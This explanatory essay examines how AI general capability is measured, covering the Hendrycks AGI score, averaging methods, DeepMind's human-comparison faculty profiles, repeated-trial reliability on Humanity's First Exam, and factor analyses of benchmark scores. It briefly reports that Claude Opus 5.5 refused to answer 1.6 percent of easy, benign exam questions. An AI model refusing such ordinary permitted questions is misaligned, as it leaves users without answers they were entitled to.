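These scores are now more than a year old. In August 2026 the project's website, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a later model. Other tests give some idea of which weaknesses have shrunk.

AI systems have almost certainly improved at adaptation since GPT-5, which scored zero for it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their card-sorting test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra has come close to a perfect score on those games with OpenAI's own harness. A system that can learn an unexplained game by seeing the results of its actions should have little trouble working out a card-sorting rule.

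Vision has improved but is still a weak point. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score more than 80 percent on five separate benchmarks. On one of these, which asks questions about scientific charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 69.5 percent in late 2025, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4 percent. By November 2026, the five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96 to 98 percent of its easy questions correctly on the first try. Across all the models tested, 73 percent of the remaining errors were visual.

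There is less evidence about long-term memory storage, GPT-5's most serious weakness. Astra invents efficient shorthand while it plays a game, but Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that it discards each notation after use, so nothing carries over to the next task. This is a single secondhand observation. AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Astra's total score would probably be well above 57, but any exact figure would be a guess.

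### When does a workaround count as the ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a *capability contortion* when a system uses a strength to cover for a serious weakness. They argue that contortions create a "brittle illusion of general capability", and their two main examples concern memory.

The first involves the *context window*, the amount of text or other material a model can consider at one time, which the paper treats as a form of working memory. Models can't learn a company's software the way a new employee would, so programmers often put all of its code into the window whenever they need help. This is expensive, and a very full window can overload the model's attention. It also becomes impractical when the work depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

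In the second example, a model searches the internet or a database because it can't reliably recall facts from its training. The authors object that searching hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it has learned, and it has no lasting record of its own experiences.

To show that a workaround isn't the real ability, a critic has to find situations where the ability would succeed and the workaround fails. It isn't enough that these methods differ from human memory, because a capability is what a system can do, whatever happens inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't insist on a particular mechanism either. They suggest only that long-term memory "might" take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters.

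That is easy to do for the context window. A model can answer questions about a story while the story is in the window, but not after a new session begins. Starting a new session before asking the questions is therefore a fair rule. It resembles asking a person who read a story on Monday to discuss it on Wednesday without the book.

Search is harder to judge because it can stand in for knowledge of public facts, but not for memory of experience. If someone wants to know when a treaty was signed, a system that looks up the date may be more reliable than a person with a good memory, and the user has little reason to mind how it got the answer. But search doesn't help when a user asks what they decided last Tuesday, unless the system kept a record of the conversation.

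The hardest case is a system that writes notes to itself and reads them in later sessions. The rules for the memory tests ban external tools, such as internet search, but don't make clear whether a system's own notes count as external. A sensible way to decide would be to see how many of the memory tests the system can pass with its notes. These tests include applying a user's preferences a week later without a reminder, matching voices with names, and redrawing a diagram. If a system with notes passed them all reasonably quickly, it would be hard to deny that it had long-term memory in the sense that matters for capability.

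A disadvantage of keeping notes is that the writer must guess what will matter later. People often remember a detail that seemed trivial at the time. Astra had this problem with notes in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The scoring rules are not entirely consistent about tools. They forbid search when testing for hallucinations but allow it for questions about current affairs. They also give points for producing detailed images, which the authors admit people can't do without a pencil or a computer. Musser describes a more generous view, in which a language model's ability to use other programs to make up for its weaknesses is part of what makes it general. That view is reasonable for judging a finished product, but it makes a profile of separate abilities less useful, because a high memory score would no longer show whether the model remembers things or looks them up.

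### Averages that punish weakness

A system can use a workaround to make up for a weak ability with a strong one. The total score also lets strengths offset weaknesses, because ten points for mathematics raise it as much as ten points for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could therefore look general while completely lacking something essential. He proposes an average that penalizes uneven scores.

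His method uses the *generalized mean*, a family of averages that depend on a number p. For n scores, written s₁ to sₙ, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Lowering p gives more influence to the weakest scores:

- When p is 1, the result is the ordinary or *arithmetic* mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses point for point.
- As p approaches 0, the result becomes the *geometric* mean, the nth root of the product of the scores.
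- When p is −1, the result is the *harmonic* mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for every score.
- As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the *minimum*, so nothing can make up for the weakest score.

For system A, which scored 90, 90, 90 and 10, the harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10), or 30. System B's four scores are all 70, so its mean is 70 for any value of p.

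To avoid depending on a single value of p, Fourati averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This *area measure* is the area under the curve of results divided by the curve's width. He applied it to the two OpenAI models, using an earlier total of 58 percent for GPT-5.

| Rule | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 70 | 0 | 16 |
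| Harmonic mean | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Area measure | 51 | 70 | 7 | 24 |

On the area measure, GPT-5 drops from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way. Its geometric mean in this table looks odd, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage and a geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero.

The figure is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny constant, 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. He needs to do something of the kind because a score of zero would also make the harmonic mean impossible to calculate. He describes the constant as the smallest competence that a test could detect. But no test in the battery can distinguish a millionth of an ability from a thousandth, so the choice is arbitrary. It also has a large effect. The results below use GPT-5's published profile, with its total of 57, and write each score as a fraction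 of full marks:

| Constant | Geometric mean | Area measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 31% | 28% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15% | 23% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4% | 22% |

Even the scale of the scores affects the result. Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a constant of 10⁻⁶ would give a geometric mean of about 10 percent. The formula gives his figure of 16 percent when the scores are fractions.

The area measure is much less sensitive to the constant, because the constant barely affects the result when p is well above 0 and the result is close to zero when p is well below 0. The range of p matters more. If p ran only from 0 to 1, GPT-5's area measure would be about 45 percent. Fourati argues that his range includes both lenient and strict averages without going to extremes. This is reasonable, but other ranges would also fit that description.

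A single zero also makes these averages very sensitive to small changes. If a new version of GPT-5 passed the story-recall test and was otherwise identical, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58. Its geometric mean, with Fourati's constant, would rise from 15 to 49, although the system would still have almost no long-term memory. An increase that large is hard to defend for remembering one story, though Fourati considers it a strength of his approach that modest improvements in the weakest abilities raise the result disproportionately.

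The method works better when no score is zero. Fourati also applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro got an area measure of 67 percent, a little below its arithmetic mean of about 72 percent. He cautions that such a score doesn't measure progress toward AGI unless the benchmarks cover every essential ability. These 17 didn't test whether a model could remember information from one week to the next.

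One of Fourati's two arguments for being strict is that his results resemble scores on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, which is closer to his 24 percent for the model than to 58 percent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles and a percentage of human ability are different quantities. The comparison is also outdated, since contest systems now solve more than 90 percent of those puzzles and nobody would conclude that they are 90 percent of the way to AGI.

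His better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues agree in principle, and compare the mind to an engine limited by its worst parts. The published profiles show that this doesn't always happen. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage, because solving a one-page problem doesn't require remembering last week, though managing a six-month project does. A missing ability can be disastrous or irrelevant, depending on the work, so no single value of p can be right for all of it.

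The choice of average also doesn't affect which systems qualify as AGI under the paper's definition. AGI requires a score of 100 percent, so a system must get full marks for all ten abilities, and every generalized mean of ten perfect scores is 100 percent. The dispute is only about how far an imperfect system is from AGI.

### Objections to the score

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to reward breadth. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the theory divides the mind into abilities. Older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the nine resulting abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 percent.

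Speed and hearing are questionable requirements for general intelligence. A person born deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing and some for working memory, yet may be as intelligent as anyone. A machine that took a minute to answer every question could still be a brilliant scientist. The score includes both because they are broad abilities in the theory of human intelligence behind it, and because it is meant to test more than text. Those are reasons to include hearing and speed in a profile of human abilities, but they don't show that an AGI needs them. The two make little difference to GPT-5's total, which would be 60 percent without them. They matter more at the top of the scale, because a system missing even one point doesn't count as an AGI.

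Another objection is that much of the grading depends on human judgment. The paper provides descriptions and examples, not a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so different graders may reach different totals. The paper presents this as an advantage, because developers can train a model on a fixed benchmark or close imitations of it, whereas a grader can reword the questions or use whatever tests are best at the time. This should make the score harder to game, but it also makes results harder to compare. If one team scored GPT-5 in 2025 and another scored its successor in 2027 with different tests, part of any difference could come from the graders. Outsiders also can't reproduce the four points for induction exactly, because the Raven's problems are private.

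Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the weights, the kinds of input, the conditions for the memory tests and the method of adding up the scores were discretionary. He adds that a test developed for people doesn't keep its construct validity when a machine takes it. For instance, repeating a short list of words in order is informative about a person because human attention is limited. A language model has the whole list in its context window, so the same result is much less informative. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this point. They treat Raven's matrices as a measure only of abstract reasoning in AI, although the test is a good guide to overall intelligence in people.

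The theory is also in dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "the most empirically validated model of human cognition", but they refer readers to two critical reviews from 2019. The psychologists it is named after disagreed about its top layer, since Carroll believed in a general factor and Horn did not. The dispute does limited damage to the AGI score, because the score does not use a general factor and few critics would deny that reasoning, memory and vision are worth testing. But it does weaken any claim that there are exactly ten abilities or that they deserve equal weight. The paper also concedes that its examples are in English and reflect particular cultures. In one, the system must supply the next word of "White Christmas" after the recording stops.

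The paper answers several of these objections by publishing the full profile along with the total score, which it provides "for convenience" and acknowledges could mislead. For example, a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia. With the profile, readers can apply different weights, leave out hearing, or decide that a high mathematics score should not offset a low memory score.

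Forecasts of the total score don't show which abilities a model would lack. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A model could pass that threshold while missing four of the ten points for long-term memory storage. For example, it might remember every story and phone number but fail to connect a new colleague's face with a name.

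## Comparing a system with a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues chose many of the pass marks in their AGI score themselves, and only some of the marks depend on how people did on the same test. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in which every result would compare the system directly with people. The system and a large sample of people would do the same tasks, and evaluators would report the share of people the system outperformed in each of ten areas, without calculating a total score.

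### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues call the areas *faculties*. Eight are basic:

- *Perception* is taking in information from images, sound or text.
- *Generation* is producing text, speech, movements or computer commands.
- *Attention* is focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- *Learning* is gaining new knowledge or skills.
- *Memory* is keeping information over time.
- *Reasoning* is drawing valid conclusions.
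- *Metacognition* is knowing one's own abilities and limits, and noticing one's mistakes.
- *Executive functions* include planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks.

The other two are composites that draw on several basic faculties. *Problem solving* is finding solutions in a particular subject, and *social cognition* is interpreting other people and responding appropriately. Metacognition and social cognition have separate entries in this list but not among the ten abilities in the AGI score. The list leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware.

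One hypothesis is that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can, but researchers have yet to establish this.

### What a profile would show

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private to limit contamination, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the testers work out where the system falls in the range of human scores for each faculty.

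If the scores for each faculty aren't combined into a total, excellent reasoning can't hide a poor memory. Strengths can still offset weaknesses within a faculty, because its score combines the results of different tasks. For example, perception covers vision, hearing and text, so a system that handles text perfectly but sees badly might score near the human median. Performance also varies within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max in color perception.

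Burnell and colleagues describe profiles for three hypothetical systems. One falls below the human median in at least one faculty, one is above the median in all ten faculties, and one reaches the 99th percentile in all ten.

They interpret a profile that falls below the median in some faculties as a sign of significant weaknesses, and argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But most people fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5 across people, only about one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024. A system could therefore fall below the median in some faculty and still be no more uneven than a typical adult. The size of the shortfall matters more, because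 memory at the 1st percentile would be crippling, while memory at the 45th would be unremarkable.

On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in everything. Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize a system that did so further, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 1 percent chance of including anyone with a talent found in one person in 100,000. Leaked questions, or tasks that don't isolate the faculty they are supposed to test, could also inflate the result.

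A stronger requirement would be to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention this option but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum depends on one person's result and tends to rise as the sample grows.

### Building the missing tests

Nobody appears to have published a full profile of a real system, partly because many of the tests don't exist. Useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world. The largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened a hackathon with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five faculties.

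*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won the prize for executive functions. It consists of simple turn-based games in which something, such as the goal, changes partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. A Claude Haiku model spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and continued even after writing that this was "a critical mistake".

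All five people who tried the harder set of games found them easy, which is some evidence that the games are simple for people. But five people are too few to give a system a percentile rank, since it can only outperform 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of them. The designer also doubts that success at the games would carry over to real work, because the games don't closely resemble it and haven't shown stable results across prompts.

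*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which tests planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. A separate program finds the best possible schedule, and a model's score depends on how close its schedule comes to that one. The models' average score fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots. The published results don't include scores for people. Most people would probably also struggle to fill 3,360 slots without software, so the drop doesn't show that models plan worse than people do.

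Attention may be particularly hard to isolate. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) used two language models to rate how much each question in a set of tests demanded of 18 abilities. The models' ratings didn't agree reliably for attention or for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) includes 60 questions on attention and also covers the other four neglected faculties. It adapts established experiments from cognitive science, so its construct validity is better supported than that of a newly invented game, at least for people.

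The hackathon also departed from the framework's preference for private tests. Its intended outcome included open-source results, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk about Kaggle. Other researchers can check and reuse a public test, but developers can also train on it.

### Which people?

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They reason that real situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop through education and only fully have as adults. A sample of all adults would presumably set a slightly lower standard, and experts would set a much higher one. Starting at level 2 of their grid, Morris and colleagues compare systems with people who have the relevant skill.

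The most demanding standard compares a system with the best human in each area, so it would have to match the best physicist at physics and the best negotiator at negotiation. Burnell and colleagues write that a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have would be a historic milestone. Their description sounds closer to this standard than to beating the median adult.

The choice of people matters most for specialized work. Nearly every adult can count the mugs in a picture, so the median adult does about as well as the best. But very few adults can interpret an X-ray, so a system that does it much worse than a radiologist may still do far better than the median adult.

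Whether "human level" means one person or a panel can matter even for easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google published in November 2026, reports human results for 136 questions. Four people answered each one, working alone with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On average, a person was right 90.8 percent of the time. Since at least three of the four were right on every question, a panel that went with the majority would have scored 100 percent. A model that scores 95 percent would therefore beat the average person working alone but not the panel.

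The panel got a perfect score because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three people answered correctly. At least three people were right on only 79.7 percent of the original 315 questions. This selection probably also makes the individual score of 90.8 percent a little high, since some questions will have been kept because the people who were given them happened not to make a mistake.

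The sample also falls short of what Burnell and colleagues had asked for, although Burnell also worked on the exam. The researchers excluded anyone who had written or reviewed a question, but they don't report the participants' ages or education. Small or loosely described samples are common in this field. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 percent on a set of visual tasks, while the best model scored 10.6 percent. Three people are enough to make a gap that wide convincing, but would be too few if the model had scored 90 percent.

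### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* was designed mainly to measure how reliably models answer easy questions. The researchers started by collecting mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions. The final set covers 20 categories, such as counting objects, reading charts and following simple rules. A question qualified only if it required no expertise, a wrong answer would look absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

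The researchers then wrote close variants of each question. They changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but kept the logic and difficulty the same. After further checks they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions altogether.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, on at least one of four tries, and on all four. The strictest measure is the chance of getting every question in a family right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. Results for four of the models show how differently they behave:

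| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged only 86 percent on the strictest measure. Some drop is inevitable. A model that was right 98 percent of the time and made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 72 percent of the time (0.98^16 ≈ 0.72).

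GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it tends to miss the same questions each time. Its first three scores are almost identical, so it must get nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Flash-Lite is erratic. It solves 84 percent of the questions at least once but only 53 percent on all four tries. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions on which its answers varied.

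A system can be uneven across repeated tries at one question as well as across tasks. A capability floor, as Morris and colleagues use the term, doesn't capture this unless testers repeat each test. Burnell and colleagues listed variation between tries as a source of uncertainty in a profile, but users also need to know about it as a property of the system. Suppose two systems both score 90 percent. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, and the other fails any question one time in ten. Users can learn which kinds of questions the first system fails and avoid them, but asking it again won't help. With the second, any single answer might be wrong, but users can ask several times and take the most common answer.

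Consistent failures can also be limited to one version of a question. When one of the 12 best models had any failures in a family, it usually had trouble with only one question and solved the other three on all six tries. Different models often fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the researchers had checked that its logic matched that of the others. Testing only one version of a task may therefore misrepresent a model's ability, even with many repetitions.

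The strictest score also counts failures that have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6 percent of tries, and one refusal is enough to fail a family. Counting the refusals as correct would raise its score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

### Mistakes in seeing

Visual errors make up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and most of them came from misjudging a position, direction or path, or from miscounting objects. The share depends partly on the exam's content, since 58 percent of the questions include an image. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a different visual benchmark, also found that perception was the largest source of error, at 53 percent of failures across 24 models.

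Extra reasoning helps far more with mathematical and rule-following questions than with vision. When the researchers switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its strictest score for mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while its score for vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. Thinking longer does little to help a model that has misread a picture at the start.

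People have the opposite pattern. On the original 315 questions, they did best on vision (84 percent correct) and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the categories that people found easier tended to be harder for models. This is clear evidence of jaggedness relative to people. However, the researchers caution against comparing the absolute scores, because the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

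### Choosing questions that models fail

Because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, the exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. A model that gets 3 percent of these questions wrong would probably get far fewer wrong in ordinary use. The selection is still useful for finding weaknesses, and Google is extending it with a three-week hackathon that offers $50,000 for more tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

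Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers didn't directly select most of the failures. These failures show that new models still have some of the weaknesses of earlier ones. The selection could even make the new models look better than they are, since nobody searched for weaknesses unique to them.

The researchers also removed questions that people tended to miss, which favored people in the comparison. Even so, 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try than the average person, who scored 90.8 percent. Each question is easy enough that most people get it right, but few people would get them all right.

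People didn't have to meet the consistency rule. Each person answered a question once and didn't see its variants, so the human figure corresponds to a model's score on one try. If people's mistakes were random slips, a person who was right 90.8 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21 percent of the time, a lower score than all but one of the models. At the other extreme, if people who got a question right once always got it and all its variants right, they would score about 91 percent.

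The real figure is probably between these two. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent is slightly above both, so the exam gives no reason to think the best model is less reliable than one person working under the same conditions. Most of the other models score between the two figures, so the exam can't establish whether they are more or less reliable than a person.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no human result for the strictest measure. They point out that the gap between what models can do once and what they can do every time is almost the same for the 86 families whose original question all four people solved. This is good evidence that the gap doesn't come from questions that people also find hard. But four people each answering correctly once doesn't show how often one person would be right 16 times.

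A fully equal test would be hard to run, because a person would remember the question from one try to the next and a model would not. Researchers could at least give each person all four questions in a family, scattered among others, and compare the results with a model's single try at each.

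## The search for a general factor across AI models

If AI models that did well on one kind of test did equally well on every other kind, a single score would give nearly as much information as a profile with ten separate results. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate closely enough for psychologists to summarize them with a general factor. Since 2023, researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

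### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 15 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 15 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 25 |
| 5 | 90 | 75 | 35 |

Researchers first convert each score to the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the models' average on that benchmark. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Here mathematics and coding correlate at 0.98, mathematics and pictures at 0.95, and coding and pictures at 0.91.

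The next step is to find a few dimensions that account for these correlations. The simplest method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the variation that remains. In this table, the first dimension gives the three benchmarks almost equal weights and accounts for 97 percent of the variation, so a model's position on it is enough to reconstruct all three scores fairly accurately. *Factor analysis* is similar but sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark, so it usually gives a lower percentage for the same data. To decide how many dimensions to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on random numbers and discard any dimension that accounts for no more variation than its random counterpart.

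The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. With k benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first principal component accounts for at least this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, the first principal component must explain at least 63 percent of the variance with four benchmarks, but at least 52 percent with thirty. A study with few benchmarks can therefore report a stronger general factor than a study with many, even if the correlations are the same.

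### Three factors or one

The early studies seemed to disagree. Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's ten faculties, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 language tasks. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict ordinary text. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text.

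The sample was small, and the three factors reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit for which 0.95 is usually acceptable. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found similar factors. But the reasoning factor depended heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model, which scored above 3 on it. No other model scored higher than 1.04, and 23 of the 29 were below average.

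In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one strong factor in a much larger sample. They collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and cut the list to 591 by removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

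Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory below the general factor, but a model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. The data fitted a general factor plus a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

Both data sets contain a strong common dimension, and part of the disagreement between the two studies is about whether to report it as one factor or several. The average correlation in Burnell's data was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single principal component would account for at least 57 percent of the variation. Burnell and colleagues used a method that redistributes variation among factors to make them easier to interpret, and their three factors were positively correlated.

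Later studies have mostly reported a single general factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component accounted for 75 percent of the variation in models' scores on eight Danish-language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for the same share in a larger set of models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reported the highest figure, 90 percent.

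| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component, 90% |

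The last of these papers also suggests that the factor is weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onward. The paper links the drop to models that reason at length before answering, which may have separated skill at reasoning from breadth of knowledge. Four models are far too few to establish this, as the paper acknowledges. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would, on average, account for about 60 percent of the variation.

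*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, compared several possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. One assumed that the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, and another assumed a single ability behind all of them. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark narrowly gave the best predictions of held-out answers. A total score therefore misses something systematic about each benchmark, although much of what the benchmarks measure is shared.

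### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has turned the common dimension into a published score. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. No model has results on all of them, because older benchmarks become too easy and newer ones didn't exist when older models came out. The index connects the benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If some models were tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and others on 2 and 3, the results on benchmark 2 link the two groups.

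The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In simplified form,

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,(C - D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 50 percent on it, a model at 150 should score 73 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent.

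A single scale works well for this purpose because scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. The second figure is high for such different tasks, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that benchmarks covering many years give inflated correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost everything.

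The index can rank models without measuring how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same objection to the index and to IQ, that a rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the first dimension. In the data behind the index, the first principal component accounted for about half the variation. The second component was barely larger than expected by chance, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at tasks that involve operating software and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

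Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which could strengthen or blur such a pattern. Still, "Claudiness" fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding, so it probably reflects a real difference in what the companies trained their models to do.

### A strong factor in jagged models

The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival way of measuring AI abilities, argues that language models cannot both have only one to three underlying capabilities and be jagged. Both can be true if a factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how each model's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's.

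The five invented models have both a general factor and jagged abilities. Suppose people average 50 in mathematics, 50 in coding and 80 on the picture puzzles, with a standard deviation of 20 on each. Model 5 is then 2 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, 1.25 above in coding and 2.25 below on pictures. Its jaggedness index, as Morris and colleagues define it, is 1.85. Model 1 is worse at everything but has a lower index, 1.31. The index caps distances from the human average at 3 standard deviations, so Model 1's picture score, which is 3.5 below, counts as 3 below. The general factor still accounts for 97 percent of the variation, because models that are better at mathematics are also better at pictures, though all of them are bad at pictures.

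Suppose every model scored 60 points higher on the picture puzzles. Model 5's jaggedness index would fall to 0.51, but the general factor would be just as strong. Correlations depend only on each model's distance from the average of the models, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. This means a factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share equally.

The ADeLe Team makes nearly the same point in its criticism of factor analysis. An ability that almost every model has, or that almost every model lacks, won't appear as a factor. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so that test couldn't contribute to any factor that distinguished them. This is a good reason not to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities a model has. It also explains how models can have uneven abilities even when the analysis finds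 a strong factor.

Uneven abilities weaken the general factor when models have different strengths and weaknesses. If some models were excellent at pictures and poor at mathematics while others were the reverse, the correlation between scores in the two areas would fall. Claudiness is a small example of this kind of difference between models.

### What might produce the correlations

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical pattern and as a single capacity that causes the pattern. The studies above give strong evidence of the pattern, but showing that a single capacity causes it requires ruling out several other good explanations.

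One possible explanation for the general factor is that larger and newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. That would account for about 29 percent of the variance in the factor scores. Parameter counts don't reflect the amount or quality of the training data, so the full effect of scale is probably larger. If scale raises every score, the factor is useful for forecasting but may reflect the resources that went into a model more than any particular mental ability.

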